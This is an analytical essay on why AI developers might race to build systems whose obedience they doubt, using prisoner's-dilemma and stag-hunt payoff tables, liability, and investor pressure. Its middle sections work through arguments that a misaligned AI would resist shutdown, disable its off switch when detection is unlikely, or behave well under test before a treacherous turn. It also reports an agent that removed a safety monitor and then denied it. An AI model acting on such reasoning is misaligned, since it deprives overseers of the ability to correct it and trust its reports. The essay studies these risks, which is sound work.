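# Would AI systems obey their owners, and why might owners race to build them anyway?

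## The question, and the games used to describe it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems, with money from investors and growing attention from governments. Many of the people who build them think a future system could escape human control and do enormous harm. In July 2026, more than a thousand people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", about the "real risk" that AI development could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Thompson (2026) observed in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that most people who sign such letters then go back to work and build more powerful AI. In September, Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, resigned over the danger. Evan Hubinger, the company's lead researcher for alignment science, publicly agreed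 with him, saying "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", but stayed at Anthropic.

In October, Anthropic similarly warned prospective investors that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

An AI system that nobody can stop would harm its owner along with everyone else, whereas the owner of a polluting factory can avoid the pollution by living upwind. Such a harm is called a shared risk because it would fall on builders and non-builders alike. Why, then, would an owner build a system that might cause it?

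The answer depends partly on whether the systems would comply. An AI system complies if it does what its owner intends, and accepts correction and shutdown, even when it could do otherwise. That last condition is needed because the good behaviour of a system too weak to resist is little evidence of how a stronger one would behave. The decision to build would be puzzling only for an owner who was unsure of compliance.

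An owner can doubt that an AI system would obey and still build it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) give an example in which the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually all fields that matter. Its leaders believe that building it carries a 10% chance of a ruinous loss of control. They also believe that if they abstain, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, and they consider being at China's mercy no better than extinction. They therefore build, because 10% is less than 20%. Better evidence about compliance could change the 10% but not the 20%, because they consider the outcome equally bad whether China controls its superintelligence or loses control of it.

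Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. Official definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term only for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Coxon fears systems that actively escape, and these are also the systems that it is most puzzling for owners to race to build.

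### Who the owners are

An owner is whoever holds the legal right to direct an AI system and profit from it, whether a company, its shareholders or a state. Owners' interests only partly overlap, and one company can contain several owners.

Anthropic is a useful example because its share offering disclosed how the company is governed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders largely run the company through a special class of share. Together with the employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which takes over once enough founders have left. Members of the public who buy ordinary stock get a claim on the company's value but little say in how fast it builds. The company is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a mission to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic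 IPO storylines to watch* (Axios, 2026) suggested that some investors might value the stock less for that reason, presumably because they expect the mission to conflict with profits at times. Creditors and landlords also put pressure on the company. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, which Anthropic needs growing revenue to pay for.

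The same disaster can also matter more to some owners than to others. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compared the about 69,800 words on risk factors in Anthropic's filing with 15,600 for Meta. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that the filing has little on the risks to the rest of the public. That is roughly what one would expect of a document for people deciding whether to buy shares, where a catastrophe counts as one more way to lose money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, deliberately count catastrophe the same way. In their model of two profit-maximising firms, a disaster ends both firms' profits and does them no other harm. They note that firms which also counted the losses to society would find restraint easier.

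Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, take a state's self-interest to be mainly survival, prosperity and its position among other states. They add that the people who decide for a state also play games of their own. For example, an American president's party wants to win the next election, and a policy that helps it win may be bad for the country over twenty years.

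### One table, three games

Game theory can show how these valuations turn into decisions. Suppose two owners, A and B, each choose to hold back or to build without knowing the other's choice. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one owner, counting everything that owner cares about.

Suppose each owner gets 0 if both hold back. If one is first to build a system that complies, that owner gets 10 and the rival gets −10. The difference, here 20, is the winner's advantage. If either owner loses control of a system, both get −20. An owner who builds alone is certain to be first and has a 10% risk of losing control. If both build, each has an even chance of being first, and the risk of a loss of control rises to 15% because both are hurrying and a second system could also go wrong.

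An owner who builds alone has a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of −20, for an average payoff of 9 − 2 = 7. The owner who holds back has a 90% chance of −10 and the same 10% chance of −20, for an average of −9 − 2 = −11. If both build, each is as likely to win as to lose, so those payoffs cancel and leave a 15% chance of −20, for an average of −3. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| Disaster costs 20 | B holds back | B builds |
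| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −11, 7 |
| **A builds** | 7, −11 | −3, −3 |

A's best response is the choice that gives A the most, given B's choice. If B holds back, A gets 7 by building and 0 by holding back. If B builds, A gets −3 by building and −11 by holding back. Building is therefore A's best response either way, and B's too, because B faces the same payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The only one here is for both owners to build, although both would prefer that neither did.

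This is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later named it (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*). In the usual story, police question two suspects separately, and each does better by betraying the other, no matter what the other does.

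Promises do not help much in this game, because each owner gains by breaking its own promise even when it fully trusts the other to keep theirs. The payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 8 on anyone who builds would make holding back the better choice whatever the other owner does, provided somebody could impose it. Cutting the winner's advantage from 20 to 4, say by a binding deal to share the benefits, would also work, because neither owner would then want to build alone.

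Now leave everything as it was except the cost of disaster, and raise that from 20 to 120.

| Disaster costs 120 | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −21, −3 |
| **A builds** | −3, −21 | −18, −18 |

If B holds back, A does best to hold back as well, since 0 is better than −3. If B builds, A still prefers to build, since −18 is better than −21. The game has two equilibria, one where both owners hold back and one where both build, and both owners much prefer the first. An owner builds only out of fear that the rival will. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will turn up.

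Holding back doesn't strictly require a penalty here, but each side must be confident enough that the other will hold back too. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. If disaster meant a loss of 150, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that B will. Katzke and Futerman suggest a conditional commitment, in which one side credibly binds itself to hold back if the other does. Abraham and colleagues stress verification, meaning ways for each country to check what the other is doing.

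Raise the cost of disaster once more, to 300.

| Disaster costs 300 | B holds back | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −39, −21 |
| **A builds** | −21, −39 | −45, −45 |

A now does better to hold back whatever B does, because joining a race that B has already started adds more danger than the chance of winning is worth. The only equilibrium is for both to hold back. Game theorists call this a harmony game. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests, includes it among its standard two-player games under the name "No Conflict". This result assumes that a second builder raises the risk. If only the winner's system could cause the disaster, and a second builder did not make that system any less safe, an owner facing a determined rival would always have some reason to try to finish first.

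Disaster is 2, 12 and 30 times as bad as losing to the rival in the three tables, which are otherwise identical. Making disaster more likely has a similar effect to making it worse. The pattern also holds in Fudenberg and Koh's much richer model, where in equilibrium firms always race when risk is low, may race or pace themselves when it is moderate, and always pace themselves when it is high.

The physicist Arthur Compton's preferences clearly match the third table. Katzke and Futerman recount that, when discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind. By contrast, the American leaders in Katzke and Futerman's own example consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction.

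Each owner acts on how large a loss it believes disaster would bring, and the two may disagree. Suppose B puts that loss at 20 and A puts it at 120. B builds regardless of what A does, and A's best response is to build too, so one unworried owner is enough to start a race with a worried one. If A puts the loss at 300, A stays out and B builds alone. In such cases, the first remedy is evidence that would persuade B, rather than a penalty or an inspection regime. If both owners came to believe the payoffs in the third table, there would be little left to enforce.

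Some owners would reject all three tables because they think a world where both sides build is better than one where neither does. Suppose a safe system brings medicines and growth worth 5 to everyone, whoever builds it. In the first table, the payoff when both build then rises from −3 to 1.25, which is above the 0 from mutual restraint. Game theorists call this deadlock, and it involves no dilemma. The level of risk that would reverse this preference for building depends on the stakes. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always choose the unsafe option can expect 68 points each if they avoid losing everything, compared with 59 each for two who always play safe. Always choosing the unsafe option is therefore worse for the pair once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13%.

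### Where the views part

Writers on AI disagree about which game the owners are in. The LessWrong essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* and Katzke and Futerman argue that it is a trust dilemma. In Abraham and colleagues' model, it is a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the shared harm from a disaster, and otherwise a coordination game much like the trust dilemma. Some of the disagreement is about values, since no experiment can settle how much worse extinction is than defeat. Much of the rest is about three questions of fact.

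One is how likely the systems are to disobey. This determines the 10% and 15% in the tables, and experts disagree widely about it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes some experts who find human extinction plausible and others who think that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause it, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Another question is whether rivals would continue regardless. If B is certain to build, only the right-hand column matters to A, and A should build in both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects governments that understand what AI can do to race for this reason. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic's position is that it will not slow down on its own and will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds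 in using AI to build better AI.

The last question is whether owners can agree on restraint and check that everyone keeps to it. Restraint might mean pacing, which limits how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, or a moratorium, which halts a class of systems. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty wouldn't last because either side could break out of it too easily. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could find a superintelligence project because it would look different enough from civilian AI. The answer may depend on how much a builder can hide. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can keep their newest capabilities secret for a while before releasing them.

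## Whether owners could keep AI systems obedient: the two views

Nobody has run a superintelligence, so an owner who estimates a 10% chance of losing control must base that number partly on how today's systems behave and partly on arguments about the behavior of much stronger ones. Some of those arguments are almost twenty years old, and people who know them well still arrive at very different numbers.

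### What developers ask of their systems

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version starts from five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI calls faithfulness the foundation. Under the spec's chain of command, OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

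Literal obedience isn't enough for OpenAI, whose *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgement for situations their instructions don't address. But a model that decides for itself what its owner "really" wants is no longer obeying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the company's answer to this problem. If a user is about to send an angry email they may regret, the model can point that out and help the user think, but it shouldn't treat its forecast of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. The same applies to instructions from developers and from OpenAI itself.

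A new section of OpenAI's Model Spec says that a model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, keep its actions easy to follow, and report any sign that it is misaligned or that its oversight has been compromised. It also must not get around a prohibition by delegating the task. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, highlights a practical rule for agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Even in tests, they should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise. A model that was careful only when it believed the stakes were real could do damage if it mistook a real task for a test.

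Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so a model learns little from them about hard cases. He also objects that OpenAI's new list of risks puts both misaligned goals and errors in carrying out a task under failures that originate with the model, whereas the old list separated them. He is right to want them kept apart, because a more capable system will probably make fewer errors, but if its goals are wrong, more capability makes things worse.

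Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide the models the company develops from 2027, according to Revell (2026) in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Under the draft, a model must never resist correction or shutdown, and must communicate in ways people can understand. It must also count any breach of the code as a failure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026). This rule is meant for systems that go to dangerous lengths to finish a job. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, said the company would train its models on the code after six weeks of public comment.

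Microsoft also hopes to make control easier by building less ambitious systems. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes AI that tends to be specific to one domain and works within limits, rather than an unbounded system with a lot of autonomy. A limited system would have fewer ways to disobey, but it would presumably also be worth less to its owner than an unbounded one.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI treats obedience as a solved problem. MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) quotes Microsoft's view that containing, controlling and aligning superintelligent AI is "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced". *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. It also reports that, a week before publishing the Spec, the company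 disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. The documents are therefore evidence of what owners want, but not of whether training can produce it.

### Why owners might keep control

Owners have a commercial reason to want obedient systems, since a business that buys an AI agent to pay its invoices will not keep one that pays the wrong people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give this as one reason not to expect AI to escape control. They predict that market forces will do most to keep people in charge, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth buying.

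Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse safety results and lost its licence, which they consider a big part of why it fell behind Waymo. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. They think safety caused much of the difference in the companies' commercial success. It's a good example, but much of the discipline came from regulators, who could take a licence away, rather than from customers.

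The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the most aggressive adopters set the pace of adoption, whatever the cautious ones do. Hospitals may take years to approve an AI tool for detecting sepsis, but the group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without a decision by their institutions. Millions of people also kept consulting the chatbot Grok after an untested update led it to call itself "MechaHitler".

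Buyers can also reject a system only for the faults they see. A system that did every ordinary job well, and would resist only a serious attempt to shut it down, would sell well until somebody made the attempt. The AI Futures Project also expects the most important users of advanced AI to include the AI companies themselves, which put their newest models to work on research. No outside customer can reject a model at that stage. Commercial pressure is a good reason to expect obedience in routine work, but a much weaker reason to expect it in the rare situations where disobedience would be catastrophic.

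Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing internally, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, and that well-built systems will be among the best defences against badly built ones. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

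If Amodei is right, the owner with a 10% risk can lower it by taking more care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that carelessness would make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. But he doubts that good engineering and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence, and he considers even the best current practice badly inadequate.

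This criticism seems fair. Amodei lists conditions under which the risk would be small, but he gives little reason to think that anybody can meet them for a system more capable than its makers. The criticism doesn't refute his point that the risk isn't fixed, though, so an estimate like 10% means little unless we know who is building the system and how. A careful owner can also do only so much about a careless rival's system. Amodei's hope is partly that competitors will copy good practice, which he calls a "race to the top".

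Narayanan and Kapoor have little confidence in training an AI system to have the right goals. They describe two steps to disaster: greater capabilities give AI systems more power, and that power leads to a loss of control. They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent the first step.

The owner of the agent that pays invoices can give it access to only one account with a modest balance, an idea security engineers call least privilege. A circuit breaker can stop all payments when the daily total passes a threshold. The owner can also make each payment reversible for a day, have a simpler and more reliable model review unusual payments, and bring in auditors every few months. These measures don't require anyone to know what goals the agent has. They also avoid asking a person to approve every payment, which Narayanan and Kapoor think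 would either lead the person to approve payments without checking them or cost so much that a less careful competitor would win.

These methods are cheap, and engineers have used many of them for decades. But the argument also relies on the claim that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project considers this complacent. It expects AI to open a gap over humans as clear as the one between Mozart and a tree shrew, even if smaller differences in intelligence, such as that between Mozart and Einstein, may be hard to judge. By November 2026, Amodei was describing AI as surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain". This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, which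 compares AI with people assisted by AI, but it makes their position depend heavily on the AI assistants. If people can supervise a powerful system only with the help of another, they need at least one that they can already trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor list ways their optimism could prove wrong. The competitive benefits of AI might be large enough to start an arms race. A company might be so big that its mistakes do enormous damage before the market can punish it. An agent might escape from an obscure user and copy itself. They also leave military AI out of their analysis, although states are among the owners with the most reason to race.

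Employment is a more familiar precedent. The shareholders of a drug company can't check its chemists' work, but the chemists mostly do what the company wants. Pay, audits, the threat of dismissal and the law all help. An AI system's owner can also run the system through the same situation thousands of times, record its every action and go back to an earlier version, which no employer has ever been able to do with an employee.

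However, dismissal and prison work on people because people need wages and dislike prison. They also work because a dishonest accountant has colleagues with different interests who may report the fraud. A thousand copies of one model may share the same flaw, so having one copy check another protects less than hiring a second accountant. Employers have also never had to manage staff who were better than them at everything, including telling when someone is watching.

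### Why owners might lose it

Developers train a model by rewarding behaviour they like and adjusting the model's internal numbers to make that behaviour more common. They observe the behaviour but not the goal behind it, if there is one, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward throughout training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the far right.

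"Do what the owner intends" and "do what the owner will approve of when checking" can also earn the same reward as long as the owner is checking. Language models are less likely than this agent to make crude mistakes like running past the coin, because they learn from a vast amount of human writing and usually grasp what an instruction means, and because their training covers a huge variety of situations, which rules out many wrong goals. These differences help less against a system that understands what its owner wants but pursues something else. Looking inside the model could show which goal it has, which is why so much of Amodei's argument depends on how well developers can do this.

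Steve Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to stop its owner from correcting it. Suppose its goal is to maximise a factory's output. It would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because after that it would make nothing more. It would also have a reason to acquire money and computing power, which would raise output, and to resist being given a new goal, because the factory would then make less. The argument doesn't require the system to fear death or hate anybody, and it applies to almost any other open-ended goal.

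Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) gave a mathematical version of the argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. The basic idea is to count goals. Suppose a system can end up in any of four states, one of which is shutdown, and its goal is equally likely to favour each. The chance that its goal favours staying switched on is then three in four. With a thousand possible states, the chance is 999 in a thousand.

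The counting is correct, but developers don't choose goals at random. They use training to try to give a system one of the rare goals under which it would accept shutdown, and the theorem doesn't cover how often they succeed. It also describes systems that pursue their goals optimally, which real ones don't. So the argument shows that intelligence doesn't automatically bring obedience, but it can't by itself show that owners will fail to make their systems obedient.

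Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) described one way to keep an AI system obedient in *The Off-Switch Game*. In their model, a system tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and leave the person free to stop it. Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person. Acting immediately is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Proposing is worth 5 on average if the person always judges correctly, because they allow the action when it is worth 10 and block it when it is worth −6. The system therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working.

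However, this reason depends on the system's doubt and the person's competence. If the person judges wrongly 40% of the time, proposing is worth only 1.8, and the system does better to act without asking. If the system becomes 95% sure that the action is good, acting immediately is worth 9.2, and proposing is better only if the person errs less than about 3% of the time. The owner of a very capable system would often be in roughly this position, because the system would be confident, often rightly, that it knew better. OpenAI's rule that a model should warn people without overriding them is meant for such cases, but the model has to follow it even when it estimates that acting alone would be better.

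Monitoring offers another reply to Omohundro and Bostrom, because even a system with the wrong goal may do best to obey if people are likely to catch it disobeying. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of achieving its goal if it leaves the off switch alone, a 99% chance if it disables the switch undetected, and no chance if people catch it. It then does better by disabling the switch only if the chance of getting caught is below about 9%, so fairly modest monitoring would deter it. But if its owner plans to retrain it for another purpose, and submitting would leave it only a 10% chance of achieving its present goal, the chance of getting caught would have to be at least about 90% to deter it. Monitoring is therefore weakest when a system has most to lose from correction, which is also when correction matters most. And a system that obeys only because it expects to get caught is not complying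 in the sense that matters here, since it would disobey if it could get away with it.

Owners could test for such systems, but Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system with the wrong goals would do best to behave well while weak and turn on its owner only once it was strong enough to win. He called this a treacherous turn. It becomes a bigger worry as systems get better at telling a test from real use.

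Suppose an owner starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that its system would disobey when it mattered. An obedient system always passes the owner's test, and a disobedient one passes 20% of the time. If the system passes, the owner should lower the estimate from 10% to about 2%. But if a disobedient system can usually recognise the test, and so passes 95% of the time, the same result should lower the estimate only to about 9.5%.

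Testers can respond by making their tests harder to tell from real work, watching systems in actual use, and looking inside a model for signs that it is treating a situation as a test. Experiments so far give some evidence about whether testers can keep ahead. OpenAI's rule about treating side effects as real even in tests should help with careless systems, but it can't help much with deceptive ones, because a system that would break the other rules when nobody was looking could break this one too.

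These arguments make a loss of control plausible but not inevitable. A revolt would require training to leave a system with a lasting goal of its own that conflicts with what the owner wants. The owner would also have to miss the conflict, and the system would have to be capable of winning. Limiting systems to short, narrow tasks would make several of these conditions less likely, but owners have a reason not to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge an ever-present temptation to let AI carry out larger tasks from end to end, without people supervising the steps in between. They expect the resulting risks to naturally limit how much control people give up. That seems right for risks that show up early as small, harmful mistakes, but doubtful for a system that behaves well until it can safely disobey.

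### Losing control without a revolt

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that owners could also lose control even if no AI system ever disobeyed anyone. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. This need gives people some influence even where they have no vote, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI does more of this work, institutions will have less reason to serve people. A government that draws its revenue from AI companies, for example, can more easily ignore its citizens, much as some governments with large oil revenues do.

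The owners wouldn't necessarily be safe either. Suppose a chief executive starts by asking an AI system for advice and finds that it is usually right. Overruling it usually costs money, so she does so less often. After some years, everyone who knew how to run the company without the system has left. She still has the title and the legal authority, but in practice she approves decisions she can't evaluate.

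A future like this doesn't require superintelligence to arrive suddenly. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recounts an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives deferring to AI systems on most or all big company decisions. Narayanan is one of the best-known sceptics about runaway AI. If his forecast is reasonable, people who disagree about whether AI systems would revolt may disagree much less about how many decisions owners will hand over to them.

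Delegation on this scale has a precedent. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means described large American companies that many small shareholders owned but managers controlled. Shareholders did reasonably well, which is some comfort. But they could replace the managers, and courts and rival bidders also kept some pressure on managers. An owner can replace an AI system only if another is available that the owner has more reason to trust.

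The best reply to Kulveit and colleagues is that obedient systems could help prevent the loss of control they describe. Owners could ask their AI whether they were losing control and what to do about it, and an honest system would tell them. OpenAI's Spec offers some support for this reply, since human agency is one of its five values and Newsroom America describes the aim as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect people to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

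Good advice would help an owner that had become dependent on its AI system by accident. It would help less if the owner understood the problem but couldn't afford to fix it, because a company that insisted on human judgement might lose business to one that didn't. Supervision can also become a formality, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of people who have to approve every action. A useful test of control is whether the owner could still reverse the system's decisions without unacceptable losses. If it could not, it would have lost control in every way that matters to it, even if the system were perfectly compliant. An estimate that covers only the chance of revolt, like the 10% in Katzke and Futerman's example, leaves out this kind of lost control.

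### The danger of full obedience

Reliable obedience would also be dangerous, because whoever commanded the systems could do a great deal without anyone else's consent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials, some of whom might refuse an order. Fully obedient AI would remove that obstacle. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes AI whose benefits or control are "concentrated in the hands of a few". But the company puts itself at the top of its own chain of command, and its firm limits restrain it only as long as it chooses to keep them.

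An American leader who expects China's AI systems to obey China has more reason to fear losing the race to build them than one who doesn't. Progress on making AI systems obey could therefore make building them look safer to each owner and a rival's success look more dangerous.

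## Why an owner may build anyway: private gains and shared losses

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it, such as a factory's pollution. The harm from a dangerous AI system would be only partly an externality, because the owner would suffer some of it too. That gives the owner some reason to be careful, but the reason is weaker than it might seem, because the owner keeps most of the gain from building and bears only its own part of the loss, and because other builders may cause that loss whether or not the owner joins them.

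Suppose others are already building, with a 15% risk of disaster, and one more owner joining them would raise the risk to 16%. That owner would lose 100 in a disaster. If there is no disaster, the owner would gain 10 by building, or 2 by staying out and still benefiting from better medicines and cheaper goods. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

An owner that builds has an 84% chance of 10 and a 16% chance of −100, for an average of 8.4 − 16 = −7.6. An owner that abstains has an 85% chance of 2 and a 15% chance of −100, for an average of 1.7 − 15 = −13.3. So the owner builds, even though it would much prefer the 0 it would get if nobody built.

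The risk from other builders lowers the owner's expected payoff by 15 whether or not the owner joins, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Joining raises the payoff from 2 to 10 in the 85% of cases where the others cause no disaster, an expected gain of 6.8. It also adds a 1% chance of losing that 10 and suffering the disaster's loss of 100, an expected loss of 1.1. Abstaining would be better only if joining added more than 6.8 ÷ 110, or about 6 percentage points of risk. An owner who finds the total risk appalling can therefore still expect to gain by joining.

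This limit moves a lot when the assumptions change:

| Assumption changed | Added risk above which abstaining pays |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6.2 points |
| Others' building carries a 50% risk | 3.6 points |
| A bystander gets −10 rather than 2 | 15.5 points |
| A successful builder gets 30 rather than 10 | 18.3 points |
| Disaster costs the owner 1,000 | 0.7 points |

If others are more dangerous, the owner has slightly less reason to join them, because it is less likely to survive to enjoy the gains. Fear of rivals is a reason to build only if the owner also dreads a rival's success, as in the third row, or thinks its own participation would make the outcome safer. Both beliefs are convenient for someone who wants to build. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China,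 which can help to justify pushing ahead.

The example also shows how little of the harm the owner counts. If everyone else values disaster and success as a bystander does, each of them loses about 1 from one extra point of risk. The owner gains 5.7 by joining, so the harm to six other people, out of eight billion, would outweigh its gain.

Builders can get into this position one at a time. Suppose each builder adds 1 percentage point of risk and still gets 10 if all goes well. With nine builders, each can expect 0.1, slightly better than if nobody had built. A tenth builder lowers that to −1 for each of them, but still joins because staying out while the other nine build would be worth about −7.2. The example holds each builder's level of care fixed, although competition can affect that too, and it leaves open whether this reasoning excuses the decision to build.

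### Liability, investors and money

Economists' standard remedy for an externality is to make whoever causes the harm pay for it, through a tax or court damages. Damages work badly here because a company can't pay more than it has, and its shareholders generally can't lose more than they paid for their shares.

Suppose a company worth $1.75 trillion makes a decision that adds a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $17.5 billion. If the decision raises its expected profits by $50 billion, its shareholders gain even though the expected harm is twice the expected profits. If the disaster killed everyone, no court would be left to award damages, so the law would add nothing to the deterrent of the shareholders' own deaths.

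Liability should work better for smaller accidents. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst treats AI systems going rogue as an operational risk that could cost Anthropic's investors money through lawsuits, tighter regulation, security spending or lost trust among business customers. Precautions against such incidents would probably also reduce the risk of something worse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, cites former Federal Trade Commission chair Lina Khan's argument that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. But liability, like pressure from customers, would work best against faults that show up early.

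A cautious manager may also be replaced. In the example, a manager who abstains for the owner's sake leaves the owner 5.7 worse off, and an owner who noticed would want a different manager. Anthropic's founders have some protection because their special shares largely let them run the company, but they still need staff and other people's money. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, its duty was to a nonprofit mission rather than to shareholders. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. This suggests that formal control can give less power than it appears to, although the board had complained about Altman's candour rather than his speed, so it wasn't a direct test of caution.

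The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* considers what could make a listed AI company delay its next training run. It examines the company's safety policy, its customers, the partners that finance its computing, its public shareholders and a trust set up for the purpose, and argues that only the trust might still do so. Shareholders who also held stock in the company's rivals could conceivably favour restraint, since they would gain little when one of their holdings overtook another. But that wouldn't make them want the whole industry to slow down.

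Goldman Sachs estimates that scaling AI will take more than $7 trillion over five years (cited in Mills, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, 2026). The leading companies will have to earn a profit on that investment, and Mills thinks they must outpace their competitors to do so. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June, when it had just filed to go public (Bloomberg, *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters*, 2026). In November it sold shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). By the end of the first day's trading, it was worth $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive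 growth period for the AI startup*, 2026).

Much of that value depends on growth that hasn't happened yet. Tangermann (2026) notes in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that Anthropic's revenue grew 12-fold in 2025, but it lost $42 billion that year. According to Karpf, by September 2026 the company had made a profit two quarters in a row and was describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors who paid for a share of that market would presumably pay much less for a company that had decided, alone, to stop advancing its AI. On the day of the listing, Amodei called the pull between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company".

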